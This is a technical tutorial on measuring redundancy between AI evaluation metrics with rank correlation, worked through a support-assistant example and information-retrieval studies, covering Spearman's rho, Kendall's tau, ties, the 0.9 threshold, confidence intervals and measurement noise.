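# Using rank correlation across test runs to find redundant evaluation metrics, and deciding when to merge them

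## What does it mean for two evaluation metrics to be redundant?

An evaluation metric is a rule that turns an AI system's outputs into a number. Developers usually score each new version of a system on several metrics, such as accuracy, safety and speed, and compare the scores with those of earlier versions. Loosely speaking, two metrics are redundant when someone who knows a system's score on one learns little from its score on the other. A common way to look for redundancy is to rank several systems by each metric and calculate the rank correlation, which measures how closely the two orders match, from -1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). If the correlation is high, developers may drop one of the metrics or combine the two. Whether they should depends on what they mean by "redundant", which people use in at least three ways.

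Suppose a company builds a customer-support assistant that answers questions from the company's help documents and cites the passages it relies on. The company has eight versions, A to H, and tracks two metrics. Groundedness is the share of answers that the documents support, and citation accuracy is the share of citations that support their sentence. To evaluate version A, the team asks it, say, 200 customer questions and scores the answers. Each question with its answer is a case. One pass through all 200 questions is a run, which gives one value for each metric. Because the assistant words its answers differently each time, the team may evaluate version A again with a new random seed or a fresh sample of questions. Each such run is a repeat. Repeats matter because scores vary between runs. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) puts the variation at 1 to 3 points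 for language models, even when the prompts stay the same.

The company wants an assistant that does not make things up, and it wants customers to be able to check what they read. These properties are constructs, meaning that nobody can observe them directly and a metric stands in for each. Groundedness stands in for not making things up, and citation accuracy for being checkable. A single answer can score well on one metric and poorly on the other. It may be right in every sentence but link to the wrong help page, or it may cite one passage correctly and then add an invented refund rule with no citation.

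Running overlapping metrics takes extra money and time. Many evaluations of language models are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, and each benchmark score works as a metric. Zeng and Papailiopoulos count 40 rows of language benchmarks in the release report for the model Qwen3.5 and 43 in the one for Kimi K2.5. Developers run the same benchmarks many more times before a release to compare partly trained models and design choices, which can cost thousands of dollars and take several days. Gupta, Kutlu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Correlation, Prediction and Ranking of Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* that software for scoring search engines also computes more metrics than researchers have time to analyse or space to print.

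Redundant metrics can also skew an average score, which is harder to notice. Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, examined 12 benchmarks for models that reason about physical space, as a robot must. Two of the benchmarks test pointing, which means giving the location of an object or a free spot in an image, and only one tests spatial reasoning over video. A plain average therefore gives pointing twice the weight of video reasoning, though nobody chose that weighting, and this can change which model ranks first. Similarly, if the support team's two metrics measure the same ability and the team averages them with a speed score, that ability gets two thirds of the weight.

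The question of whether metrics are redundant is older than language models. In the 1990s, research groups submitted runs of their search engines to the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), whose organiser, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, scored each run on many measures. *A Statistical Analysis of the TREC-3 Data* (Tague-Sutcliffe and Blustein, 1995) compared 42 runs on 50 queries and concluded that there was no value in using all the measures, because they ranked the runs so similarly. *Precision-at-ten considered redundant* (Webber, Moffat and Zobel, 2008) later argued that one popular measure, the share of relevant documents among the first ten results, was redundant because more complex metrics predict its value on new topics at least as well as the measure itself does.

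### Three claims under one word

Sometimes "redundant" means that one metric can be calculated from the other. Error rate is one minus accuracy, so reporting both adds no information. Other cases are less obvious. For models that predict numbers, *One Table, Many Queries* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups R², root-mean-square error and its normalised version into one family because all three depend on the squared errors. On a fixed test set, any one of them and the spread of the true values are enough to calculate the other two. We can prove this kind of redundancy with algebra, without running any systems.

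More often the claim is that two metrics put systems in the same order. This claim applies to a particular set of systems, and only data can support it. *BenchScope* (2026) gives an example from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of scores for 4,576 language models. BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, order the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.96, though no formula converts one score into the other. The paper concludes that reporting both largely duplicates the ranking within that population of models. It also calls the overlap a fundamental property of the two benchmarks, because the correlation stayed between 0.88 and 0.97 in seven subgroups of the models, including single model families and size classes. However, those subgroups all come from the same leaderboard, so this stronger conclusion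 still rests on the models listed there.

One metric can rank systems in nearly the same order as another without accurately predicting the other's values. Gupta and colleagues fitted a linear formula to predict one search metric, bpref, from another, nDCG. On a test collection from 2014, the predictions put the search engines in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.915, but they estimated the actual bpref values less accurately than guessing the average every time would have. So nDCG alone could be enough to tell which engine is better, but not whether bpref exceeds some required level, at least with that formula.

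Two metrics can also rank runs alike but differ in how sharply they separate those runs, as the TREC-3 data show. Average precision and R-precision both summarise how many of a search engine's results are relevant, and they correlated at 0.987 across the 42 runs. But when Tague-Sutcliffe and Blustein tested which runs were statistically distinguishable from the best one, average precision left 20 runs in the top group and R-precision left 28. A team that could keep only one of these metrics would therefore have had a reason to prefer average precision.

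The strongest claim is that two metrics measure the same construct. If this were true of groundedness and citation accuracy for the support assistant, a team that knew why one had dropped would also know why the other had. Ranking the versions in the same order does not establish this. If later versions of the assistant run on stronger language models, which tend to do better on almost everything, both metrics may rise together even if invented facts and misplaced links have unrelated causes. Gupta and colleagues found many strong correlations among their 23 search metrics but still warned against calling the metrics redundant or exchangeable, because correlated metrics can reflect the needs of different users. A person looking for one good web page and a lawyer who must find every relevant document want different things from a search engine, even if the same engine serves both best.

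Metrics that measure the same construct can also rank systems differently, as two short, noisy tests of one ability can. Something similar happened in the TREC-3 data, where precision at 90 percent recall correlated with the other measures at only 0.64 to 0.77. Tague-Sutcliffe and Blustein attributed the low correlations to unreliable values. They explained that the scoring rule entered a zero at full recall when a run had not found every relevant document, which distorted the measure at the high end.

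Rank correlation directly tests only whether two metrics rank the runs in the same order. It doesn't use the metrics' formulas or what their values represent, though it can provide indirect evidence about both the formulas and the construct being measured. If two metrics disagree about which of two individual cases is better, neither can be an increasing function of the other. A perfect correlation over eight runs proves much less, since two unrelated formulas may sort eight versions the same way. A high correlation is a reason to investigate whether the metrics measure the same construct, but that requires other evidence, such as whether they respond to the same changes in the system.

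Published work often conflates these claims. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) concerns methods that highlight the parts of an image behind a model's decision. It uses rank correlations among the metrics for these methods to identify which metrics measure different underlying aspects and which are redundant, inferring what the metrics measure directly from how similar their rankings are. *Principled Multi-Aspect Evaluation Measures of Rankings* (2022) treats a new measure that correlates strongly with an existing one as likely to carry redundant information. However, one of the correlations it reports is perfect by definition, because two approaches reduce to exactly the same set of labels. A correlation table can list such a coefficient of 1 beside a 0.95 that happens to hold for one batch of systems, although only the first is guaranteed to hold for other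 systems.

*An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) compares 14 metrics and uses a better label, calling a pair "potentially redundant" only if its rank correlation exceeds 0.9. Such a pair is a redundancy candidate, meaning a pair of metrics whose rank correlation passes a threshold the team set in advance, but that nobody has yet checked for a shared construct.

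### How averaging can undo an exact re-expression

Even when one metric re-expresses the other, so that a formula converts between them and a higher value of one always means a higher value of the other, the two can rank systems differently over a whole run. They are only guaranteed to rank systems identically on a single case. The standard metrics for image segmentation show why.

In segmentation, a model marks the pixels that belong to some object, such as a tumour in a scan, and the evaluator compares the marked region with the true one. Intersection over union, or J, divides the area the two regions share by the area they cover together. Dice divides twice the shared area by the sum of the two regions' areas. That sum counts the shared part twice, so it equals the union plus the intersection. Writing I for the intersection and U for the union gives Dice = 2I/(U + I), and dividing top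 and bottom by U gives

Dice = 2J/(1 + J).

Dice rises whenever J rises, so on any one image the two metrics always prefer the same prediction. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) accordingly advises that combining such closely related metrics adds no information to a ranking, and observes that Dice and J typically rank methods alike. "Typically" is the right word. Consider two systems, P and Q, on two images:

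| System | J, image 1 | J, image 2 | Mean J | Dice, image 1 | Dice, image 2 | Mean Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Q | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.182 | 0.958 | 0.570 |

System Q has the higher mean Jaccard index (0.51 to 0.50), but system P has the higher mean Dice score (0.67 to 0.57). Across these two systems, the rank correlation between the two means is therefore -1, even though an image's Jaccard index and Dice score can each be calculated exactly from the other.

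The two averages disagree because the formula relating Dice to J is curved. Near J = 0, an extra 0.01 of J adds about 0.02 to Dice, but near J = 1 it adds only about 0.005. Going from P to Q, the first image loses 0.40 of J and the second gains 0.42, a small net gain. In Dice, the same changes are a loss of 0.485 and a gain of 0.292, a net loss. Averaged Dice therefore penalises a system more heavily than averaged J does for being very bad on some images. The example is extreme, since Q is far more erratic than most real systems. But the order can flip whenever two systems have similar averages and one is more uneven, and developers choosing between two versions usually face close averages.

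Averaging doesn't cause this problem when the relation between two metrics is linear. Pang and Zhao (2026) note in *From Formulas to Protocols* that for yes-or-no masks, pixel accuracy equals one minus mean absolute error. This relation still holds after averaging, so the two metrics always rank systems the same way. For Dice and J, Pang and Zhao point to a different remedy, which is to add up the pixel counts over all images and compute each metric once from the totals. If both images in the example have a union of 100 pixels for either system, P shares 100 pixels out of 200 with the truth and Q shares 102. The pooled J is then 0.50 for P and 0.51 for Q, and the pooled Dice is 0.667 for P and 0.675 for Q, so Q scores higher on both metrics.

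Pooling favours large objects, because the images that contain them supply most of the pixels. Pang and Zhao tested this on 300 artificial masks with several kinds of imperfect prediction. When they averaged J image by image, predictions that left out small components scored 0.552, against 0.700 for the best kind. When they pooled the pixels, the scores were 0.936 and 0.970, so the missing components had little effect on the score. *RankSEG-RMA* (2025) cites the same bias to explain a growing preference for image-by-image averages, although pooled scores remain more common in the literature. Dice and J can disagree under image-by-image averaging but not under pooling, so their disagreement is becoming more relevant in practice.

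The support team faces the same choice with citation accuracy. Suppose one answer has nine citations, all correct, and another has a single wrong one. The team gets an accuracy of 90 percent if it pools all ten citations, but 50 percent if it calculates accuracy for each answer and then averages the two. Two colleagues could both follow the definition of "citation accuracy" and still rank versions A to H differently.

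## How is rank correlation between two metrics computed from a set of runs?

To find redundancy candidates, a team starts with a table that has one row for each run and one column for each metric. Ferro (2017), in *What Does Affect the Correlation Among Evaluation Measures?*, describes how researchers do this for search engines. They score every engine on every query, average each engine's scores, sort the engines by their average on each metric, and calculate how close the two orders are. The support team can do the same with its versions and customer questions. Suppose it gets these results:

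| Version | Groundedness (%) | Citation accuracy (%) | Groundedness rank | Citation rank | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 62 | 1 | 2 | -1 |
| B | 74 | 60 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 78 | 66 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 81 | 73 | 4 | 5 | -1 |
| E | 83 | 72 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| F | 88 | 79 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| G | 90 | 85 | 7 | 8 | -1 |
| H | 91 | 84 | 8 | 7 | 1 |

Rank 1 is the lowest score here, so H is the best version by groundedness and G is the best by citation accuracy. The team could instead give rank 1 to the highest score. According to StatsRef's *Rank correlation*, the direction makes no difference if it is the same for both columns.

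If version A was run three times, the simplest approach is to average those runs into one row. Otherwise A would count three times, and random differences between its runs would count as differences between versions.

### Preparing the columns

Before ranking the runs, the team should make sure that a higher number is better in every column. For error rate or response time, it can put a minus sign in front of each value. If it forgets to do this for one of two metrics that agree perfectly, their correlation will be -1.

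Some metrics are best at a middle value. If the team wants answers of about 120 words, versions that average 100 and 140 words are equally good, but raw length would rank them differently. The team can instead score each version by the negative of its distance from 120, which gives both versions -20. Forgetting the minus sign only reverses the sign of the coefficient, which is easy to correct later. But the team has to calculate the distances before ranking, because they can't be recovered from the ranks of the lengths.

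Both columns must also cover the same runs. In *Correlation and Prediction of Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, Kutlu, Khetan and Lease (2018) removed duplicate submissions and suspicious null and zero values from their search data. A zero that means "not scored" would wrongly put a run at the bottom of one ranking.

Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) show in *Ties Matter* that comparing metrics by their average correlations can mislead when the averages cover different segments. They correlated the scores of automatic machine translation metrics with human ratings, one source segment at a time, and MaTESe had a higher average correlation than Metric-X. But MaTESe often gave every translation of a segment the same score, which leaves the correlation undefined, so its average covered only 773 segments, compared with 1,133 for Metric-X. On those same 773 segments, Metric-X had the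 higher average correlation, 0.296 to 0.281.

A column should also keep the same settings throughout. Pixel Flipping, for example, evaluates explainability methods by replacing parts of an image and measuring how a model's prediction changes. The replacement pixels can be black, white or random. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* reports that changing the replacement reordered the methods so much that the correlation between two settings sometimes fell below 0.2. Two teams could therefore both report "Pixel Flipping" but rank the methods very differently.

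### Why use ranks?

A five-point gain may be easy on one metric and very hard on another. Moving citation accuracy from 60 to 65 percent might take one change to the prompt, while moving groundedness from 90 to 95 might take months. If the team compares ranks, it doesn't have to decide how many points on one metric are worth a point on the other. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kendall tau metric* notes that Kendall's tau, one of the two common coefficients, does not change under strictly increasing transformations, so the team could square every citation score and get the same tau.

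Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves and measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Deutsch and colleagues plotted an invented metric that ranked everything in the same order as the human scores, but the points followed a curve. Its Pearson correlation with the human scores was 0.71, while both rank coefficients were 1.

However, ranks ignore the size of differences. On citation accuracy, G scores one point higher than H and 23 points higher than A, but each counts as one win. Scores can change by 1 to 3 points between repeats, so some of the order in the table may be noise. A confidence interval would show how much this could affect the correlation.

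### Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau

Spearman's rho is Pearson's correlation calculated on the ranks. Without ties, there is a shortcut. Take the difference d between each run's two ranks, square it, add up the squares, and put the sum into

rho = 1 - 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² - 1)),

where n is the number of runs. In the table, six versions differ by one rank and two don't differ at all, so the squares sum to 6. With n = 8, rho = 1 - 36/504 = 0.93.

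Kendall's tau compares runs two at a time. A pair is concordant if both metrics put the same run ahead, and discordant if they don't. With C concordant and D discordant pairs and no ties,

tau = (C - D) / (n(n - 1)/2).

Eight versions make 28 pairs. The two metrics rank three pairs in opposite order (A and B, D and E, and G and H) and the other 25 in the same order, so tau = (25 - 3)/28 = 0.79.

Tau is easier to interpret. Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008), in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*, write it as 2p - 1, where p is the probability that both metrics put a randomly chosen pair of runs in the same order. Without ties, the two metrics agree on half of the pairs when tau is 0 and on 95 percent when tau is 0.9.

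The same two columns therefore give a rho of 0.93 and a tau of 0.79. A team that looks for redundancy candidates above 0.9 would flag the pair if it used rho but not if it used tau. The gap would be wider if A and B, C and D, E and F, and G and H swapped places in the citation accuracy ranking. No version would keep its rank, yet rho would still be 0.905, while tau would be 0.71.

A cut-off for one coefficient also can't be converted exactly into a cut-off for the other. Suppose the metrics agreed on the ranks of D to H, but citation accuracy ranked A, B and C third, first and second. The squared differences would again sum to 6, so rho would still be 0.93, but only two pairs would be discordant and tau would be 0.86. A cut-off is therefore hard to interpret if the report doesn't name the coefficient.

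### Ties

Two versions with the same score have no order on that metric. For rho, they share the average of the ranks they would have taken. For tau, the usual choice is tau-b, which keeps C - D on top but changes the denominator:

tau-b = (C - D) / √(U₁ × U₂),

where U₁ and U₂ are the numbers of pairs that are not tied on each metric.

Suppose the team rounds citation accuracy to the nearest 5 percent. A and B now tie at 60, and G and H tie at 85. Both pairs were discordant before rounding, so 25 concordant pairs and one discordant pair remain. Tau-b rises from 0.79 to 24/√(28 × 26) = 0.89, though the assistant hasn't changed.

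Other versions of tau give different values. If the team divides by all 28 pairs, it gets 0.86, but if it drops tied pairs, it gets 24/26 = 0.92, which would pass a cut-off of 0.9. Deutsch and colleagues list four variants that the Workshop on Machine Translation used between 2010 and 2022, so a method section that specifies only "Kendall's tau" may not give enough detail to reproduce a result.

Standard formulas such as tau-b need ties that carry over, so if version A ties with B and B ties with C, A must also tie with C. *Evaluating D-MERIT of Partial-annotation on Information Retrieval* (2024) explains that this rule can fail when two versions count as tied whenever the difference between them is not statistically significant. A might be indistinguishable from B, and B from C, while A is clearly worse than C.

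### Disagreements about the best systems

Rho and tau give the top and bottom of the ranking equal weight, but a team choosing a version to release cares more about G and H than about A and B.

Yilmaz and colleagues illustrate the problem using eight search systems whose true order is 1 to 8. One evaluation method orders them 4, 3, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8, and a second orders them 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 7, 5, 6. Tau is 0.64 for both, although only the second method ranks the best system first.

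They propose a top-weighted alternative, AP correlation. To calculate it, go down one ranking from the best system. At each position i after the first, count how many of the systems above it the other ranking also places above it. Call this C(i), divide it by i - 1, and average the results over all positions:

AP correlation = 2/(n - 1) × (sum of C(i)/(i - 1)) - 1.

This gives 0.24 for the method that scrambles the top half and 0.77 for the one that scrambles the bottom half.

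For the support assistant, citation accuracy gives the order G, H, F, D, E, C, A, B from best to worst. Only G is above H, and G ranks below H on groundedness, so H contributes 0 out of 1. B has seven versions above it, and six of them also rank above B on groundedness, so B contributes 6/7. The swap at the top therefore lowers the final value seven times as much as the swap at the bottom. The final value is 0.60, compared with a tau of 0.79.

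AP correlation normally treats one ranking as the truth. When neither metric's ranking can be treated that way, Yilmaz and colleagues suggest calculating it twice, with each ranking as the truth in turn, and averaging the results. In this example, both calculations happen to give 0.60.

The difference can matter even when tau is very high. In one of their examples, from the seventh TREC, they ranked search systems using only the relevance judgments for documents that a single participant's run had found. Tau with the official ranking was 0.954, but the system ranked first was 11th in the official ranking, and AP correlation was 0.864.

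Tau can also understate agreement for someone who cares mainly about the top of the ranking. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014) describes rankings of items such as web pages in which different scores order the most important items almost identically, but small differences among the many others lower tau. A team that only chooses between its best few versions might therefore reject a usable substitute. However, a top-weighted coefficient also needs a cut-off, and Ferro found no generally accepted one for AP correlation.

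### Correlation across runs and across cases

So far each data point has been a whole run. The team could instead take the 200 answers from one run of version A and check whether the better-grounded answers also have better citations. This case-level correlation can differ greatly from the run-level one.

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, set out four ways to group the scores. Applied to the support assistant, they are:

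- average each version's scores over the 200 questions, then correlate the eight averages (run level);
- correlate the 200 answers within each version, then average the eight coefficients;
- correlate the eight versions' answers to each question, then average the 200 coefficients;
- put all 1,600 answers together and calculate one coefficient.

The last option mixes differences between versions with differences between answers, so either can produce a high correlation. Kutlu and colleagues pooled their data this way for 23 search metrics because averaging over queries would have lost information. Their correlations therefore don't directly measure how similarly two metrics rank whole search engines.

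The choice of grouping can matter more than the choice of coefficient. Gao and colleagues ranked 32 automatic metrics by how well they matched human ratings of summaries, once for each combination of the four groupings with Pearson, Spearman and Kendall. The rankings all differed somewhat, and changing the grouping affected them more than changing the coefficient.

Two metrics can have a high run-level correlation even if they often disagree on individual cases, because the disagreements partly cancel out in the averages. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (Fernandes and Pereira, 2026) gives an example with two sets of relevance labels instead of two metrics. An AI model called Jev judged whether documents were relevant to search queries, and its labels exactly matched the reference labels only 53 to 65 percent of the time across four collections. But on the two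 collections also used to rank search systems, with 15 and 16 systems, the rankings from the two sets of labels had a tau of 0.90 to 0.93.

Which level to use depends on what the team would do with the remaining metric. If the team only compares versions, the run-level correlation is the relevant one. If it also uses groundedness to catch bad answers before customers see them, it needs to compare the two metrics on individual cases, including whether they fail the same ones.

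### Yes-or-no scores

Case-level scores are often binary, with each answer either passing or failing a check. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) shows that Pearson, Spearman and tau-b are equal on binary data. They also equal the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), two measures of association for yes-or-no data. This holds unless either metric's column is all passes or all fails, in which case none of the five is defined.

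Suppose that in one run of 200 answers, 150 pass both checks, 20 pass only groundedness, 10 pass only the citation check and 20 fail both. A pair of answers is concordant if one passes both checks and the other fails both, which gives 150 × 20 = 3,000 pairs. It is discordant if each answer passes a different check, which gives 20 × 10 = 200. There are 170 × 30 = 5,100 pairs that differ on groundedness and 160 × 40 = 6,400 that differ on citations. So

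tau-b = (3,000 - 200) / √(5,100 × 6,400) = 0.49.

This is also the formula for phi, and for binary data MCC and Pearson's correlation both equal phi. Spearman's correlation does too, because all the fails share one rank and all the passes share another, and replacing 0 and 1 with two other numbers in the same order doesn't change a Pearson correlation.

The mathematics is old, but Rao and Callison-Burch apply it to current practice in a survey of 24 recent papers on AI models that grade other models' outputs. They warn that listing several of these coefficients for binary grades gives a false impression of corroborating evidence, and they recommend reporting at most one. The equivalence generally fails when there is a third grade, such as "cannot assess", and it doesn't apply to the percentages in the run-level table.

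A fixed cut-off is also awkward for binary data, because phi cannot reach 1 when one check is harder to pass than the other. In the example, 85 percent of answers pass groundedness and 80 percent pass the citation check. Even if every answer that passed the citation check also passed groundedness, phi would be only 0.84, so a case-level cut-off of 0.9 would rule out this pair.

### Where the cut-off of 0.9 comes from

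Two thresholds for tau have become standard in information retrieval. Researchers often treat two rankings as equivalent when tau is at least 0.9. They usually credit this threshold to Ellen Voorhees of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, though they don't all cite the same paper. Ferro also credits Voorhees with a lower threshold of 0.8, below which the rankings differ noticeably.

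In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000), Voorhees studied whether rankings of search engines depend on who judges the documents, not whether metrics are redundant. People disagree about which documents are relevant to a query, so different judges might produce different rankings. According to *Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012), Voorhees compared rankings by average precision from different sets of judgments and found a tau between 0.841 and 0.996, with a mean of 0.938. Voorhees concluded that values above 0.9 were reliable.

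So 0.9 was roughly the correlation between rankings from the same metric when the judges changed. That gives some justification for using it as a cut-off for two metrics, because at 0.9, swapping one metric for the other changes the ranking about as much as swapping the judges. But the effect of changing judges depends on the metric. *Overview of EIREX 2010* repeated the exercise with 5,000 random pairs of judgment sets. The mean tau was 0.927 for average precision, 0.868 for precision at ten, and 0.739 for reciprocal rank, which is based on the position of the first relevant document. Under the 0.9 rule, two reciprocal-rank rankings based on different judgment sets would typically not count as equivalent.

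Sanderson and Soboroff (2007), in *Problems with Kendall's Tau*, reported that decisions based on such thresholds are less reliable than researchers had assumed. One difficulty is that tau tends to be higher when the systems' scores are spread widely, since almost any metric can tell a very bad system from a good one. For example, *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) compared human and automatic relevance judgments and found a tau of 0.89 across 75 search systems. Without the 15 weakest systems, tau fell to 0.84, which means that the two sets of judgments ranked 8 percent of the remaining pairs in opposite order.

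Ferro tested the effect of removing weak systems on a much larger scale, with 1,326 variants of search systems and eight metrics. The coefficients changed, but the way the metrics compared with one another stayed much the same. This suggests that a team can still tell which of its metrics are most alike after removing weak systems. A fixed cut-off is less reliable, because adding or removing a few poor versions can move a pair from one side of 0.9 to the other.

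Zero is also a poor baseline. Ferro cites work in which rankings still correlated at around 0.4 to 0.5 when researchers assigned relevance to the retrieved documents at random. *On rank correlation and the distance between rankings* (2009) argues that similarities between the systems practically guarantee a positive and significant tau, whatever the real relationship between the measurements. A to H are successive versions of one assistant and share most of their parts, so the same concern applies to them, and a significant tau is weak evidence that two metrics are redundant.

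The 0.9 convention has spread beyond search. It is the source of the "potentially redundant" label in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*. The researchers applied 12 ways of mapping the pixels behind a model's decision to 2,000 images, averaged each metric over the images, and calculated tau-b between the metrics. Two pairs passed, though one did so only on some of the data:

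| Pair of metrics | ImageNet, ResNet-50 model | ImageNet, VGG-16 model | CIFAR10, ResNet-50 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparseness and Complexity | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Max-Sensitivity and Avg-Sensitivity | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Model Parameter Randomization and Random Logit | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.53 |

The two sensitivity metrics measure the largest and the average change in an explanation when the image changes slightly, so they usually agree, as expected. But whether their correlation is above the cut-off depends on the images. With 12 methods there are 66 pairs. If there are no ties, three discordant pairs give a tau of 0.91 and four give 0.88, so a single pair of methods can change the result from "potentially redundant" to "not redundant".

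Three of the 12 methods were dummies, such as a random map, which the researchers included to check the metrics. Of the 66 pairs, 30 involve at least one dummy, so nearly half of each coefficient depends on how the metrics score maps that explain nothing. This could raise or lower tau, and a team choosing between real methods would want to see tau computed without the dummies.

The number of pairs two metrics can disagree about and still meet the 0.9 threshold depends on the number of systems. With 75 systems and no ties, they can disagree about 138 pairs. With eight versions, they can disagree about only one, since one discordant pair gives 0.93 and two give 0.86.

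## How many runs are needed, and what does noise do to the correlation?

The support team's rho of 0.93 comes from eight versions, and another eight would have given a different value. A confidence interval shows how different it might be. The team can't just add and subtract the same margin, because the upper end would pass 1. The Fisher transformation avoids this by converting the correlation to a scale without limits:

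z = ½ × ln((1 + rho)/(1 - rho)).

*Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (2025) explains that this makes small-sample intervals more accurate when the true correlation is close to 1 or -1. For Spearman's rho, a common approximation to the variance of z is 1.06/(n - 3), where n is the number of versions. The team's unrounded rho of 0.929 gives z = 1.65, with a standard error of √(1.06/5) = 0.46. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives 0.75 to 2.55, which converts back to a rho between 0.63 and 0.99.

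| Versions | 95% interval, variance 1.06/(n - 3) | 95% interval, variance (1 + rho²/2)/(n - 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 to 0.99 | 0.54 to 0.99 |
| 15 | 0.79 to 0.98 | 0.75 to 0.98 |
| 30 | 0.85 to 0.97 | 0.83 to 0.97 |
| 135 | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.89 to 0.95 |

The last column uses an alternative variance that grows with rho. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) lists this variance and 0.437/(n - 4) for Kendall's tau. It also warns that the Fisher method assumes normally distributed scores, and the scores in that paper generally were not normally distributed. With the paper's variance for tau, the team's value of 0.79 has an interval from 0.39 to 0.94, so the two metrics might agree on the order of anywhere from 70 to 97 percent of pairs of versions.

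Eight versions are enough to find a redundancy candidate, but not to show that the true rho is above 0.9. Even if the two metrics ranked the versions identically except for swapping one neighbouring pair, rho would be 0.98 and the lower end of its confidence interval would be 0.86. With an observed rho of 0.93, the team would need about 135 versions to raise the lower end to 0.9.

Intervals can stay wide in larger studies too. *From Repetition to Recognition* (2026) correlated metrics for systems that look for disinformation narratives. The interval for one pair of metrics ran from 0.26 to 0.72, even with 54 results.

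### Why repeats don't count as extra versions

If the team runs each version four times and enters the runs separately instead of averaging them, the formula with n = 32 gives an interval of about 0.85 to 0.97, but the data still come from eight versions.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the team has only versions A and H and runs each 50 times. Every run of H beats every run of A on both metrics, while the scores within each version vary at random. Across the 100 rows, rho will be about 0.75, with an apparent interval of 0.65 to 0.83. But the team has learned only that H is better than A on both metrics, which is a single comparison. Żatuchin (2026), whose *Dice Roll Method* is a protocol for sending the same query to a language model many times, likewise warns that treating the answers as independent observations produces too many false positives.

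A bootstrap can have the same problem. It estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing rows from the data at random, with replacement, and recalculating the correlation each time. The middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. If the team draws single runs, it again treats repeats of one version as separate versions. It should draw whole versions, keeping all of a version's repeats and both of its metrics together. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) resamples whole conversations in this way, so all eight scores for a conversation stay together.

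If each row combines a version and a dataset, rows from the same dataset share its difficulty, so the team should resample whole datasets. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had 180 scored answers but resampled the 13 questions they belonged to, because answers to the same question shared a checklist. A bootstrap is rough with so few units. For example, a bootstrap sample of eight versions contains only about five different ones on average.

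Which units to resample also depends on what the team wants to know. If it only cares about versions A to H, it can keep them fixed and resample the questions. If it wants to know whether the correlation will hold for later versions, it has to resample versions. If the questions will change as well, it should resample both.

Deutsch, Dror and Roth compared these options for the correlation between an automatic metric of summary quality and human ratings. They split the summarisation systems and the documents into random halves, calculated a 95 percent interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the Pearson correlation in the other. Over three datasets, the intervals contained that correlation 58 to 70 percent of the time when they resampled only documents, 76 to 81 percent when they resampled only systems, and 82 to 98 percent when they resampled both. Fisher intervals contained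 it 72 to 87 percent of the time.

The second half's correlation has its own sampling error, so if both halves are equally noisy, even an ideal 95 percent interval from the first half would contain it only about 83 percent of the time. By that standard, the Fisher intervals did reasonably well, but the intervals from resampling only documents were clearly too narrow.

More test cases also don't make up for having too few systems. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) compared confidence intervals based on all available test documents with intervals based only on those people had rated. When the researchers resampled systems, the extra documents narrowed the intervals by only 1 percent on one dataset and 6 percent on the other. The support team could ask 2,000 questions instead of 200 and still know little about how the metrics would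 rank a ninth version.

### How noise can lower or raise a correlation

More test cases reduce the noise in each version's score. That noise can raise or lower the correlation, and adding versions doesn't correct this.

Think of each score as a true score plus an error. The true score is the average a version would get over endless repeats, and the error is how far one run happens to fall from it. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, then

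covariance of observed scores = covariance of true scores + covariance of errors.

To turn this into a correlation, divide by the standard deviations of the two observed scores. A metric's reliability, R, is the share of its variance between versions that comes from true scores. The standard deviation of the true scores is therefore √R times the observed one, and that of the errors is √(1 - R) times the observed one. This gives

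r = t × √(R₁ × R₂) + e × √((1 - R₁) × (1 - R₂)),

where r is the observed correlation, t is the correlation between the true scores, and e is the correlation between the errors.

If the errors in two metrics are independent, noise pulls their observed correlation towards zero. Suppose the metrics have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 and an observed correlation of 0.72. Spearman's correction for attenuation divides 0.72 by √(0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 0.75, which gives an estimated true correlation of 0.96. The team would not have flagged the pair as possibly redundant based on the observed value.

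Suppose the true correlation t between two metrics is 0, but each has a reliability of 0.5 and their errors correlate at 0.8. The observed correlation is 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.40, all of it due to noise. Spearman's correction would divide 0.40 by 0.5 and give 0.80, which is even further from the true value of 0.

When both metrics have the same reliability R, the formula reduces to r = R × t + (1 - R) × e, a weighted average of the true-score correlation t and the error correlation e. Noise therefore raises the observed correlation whenever the errors correlate more strongly than the true scores do.

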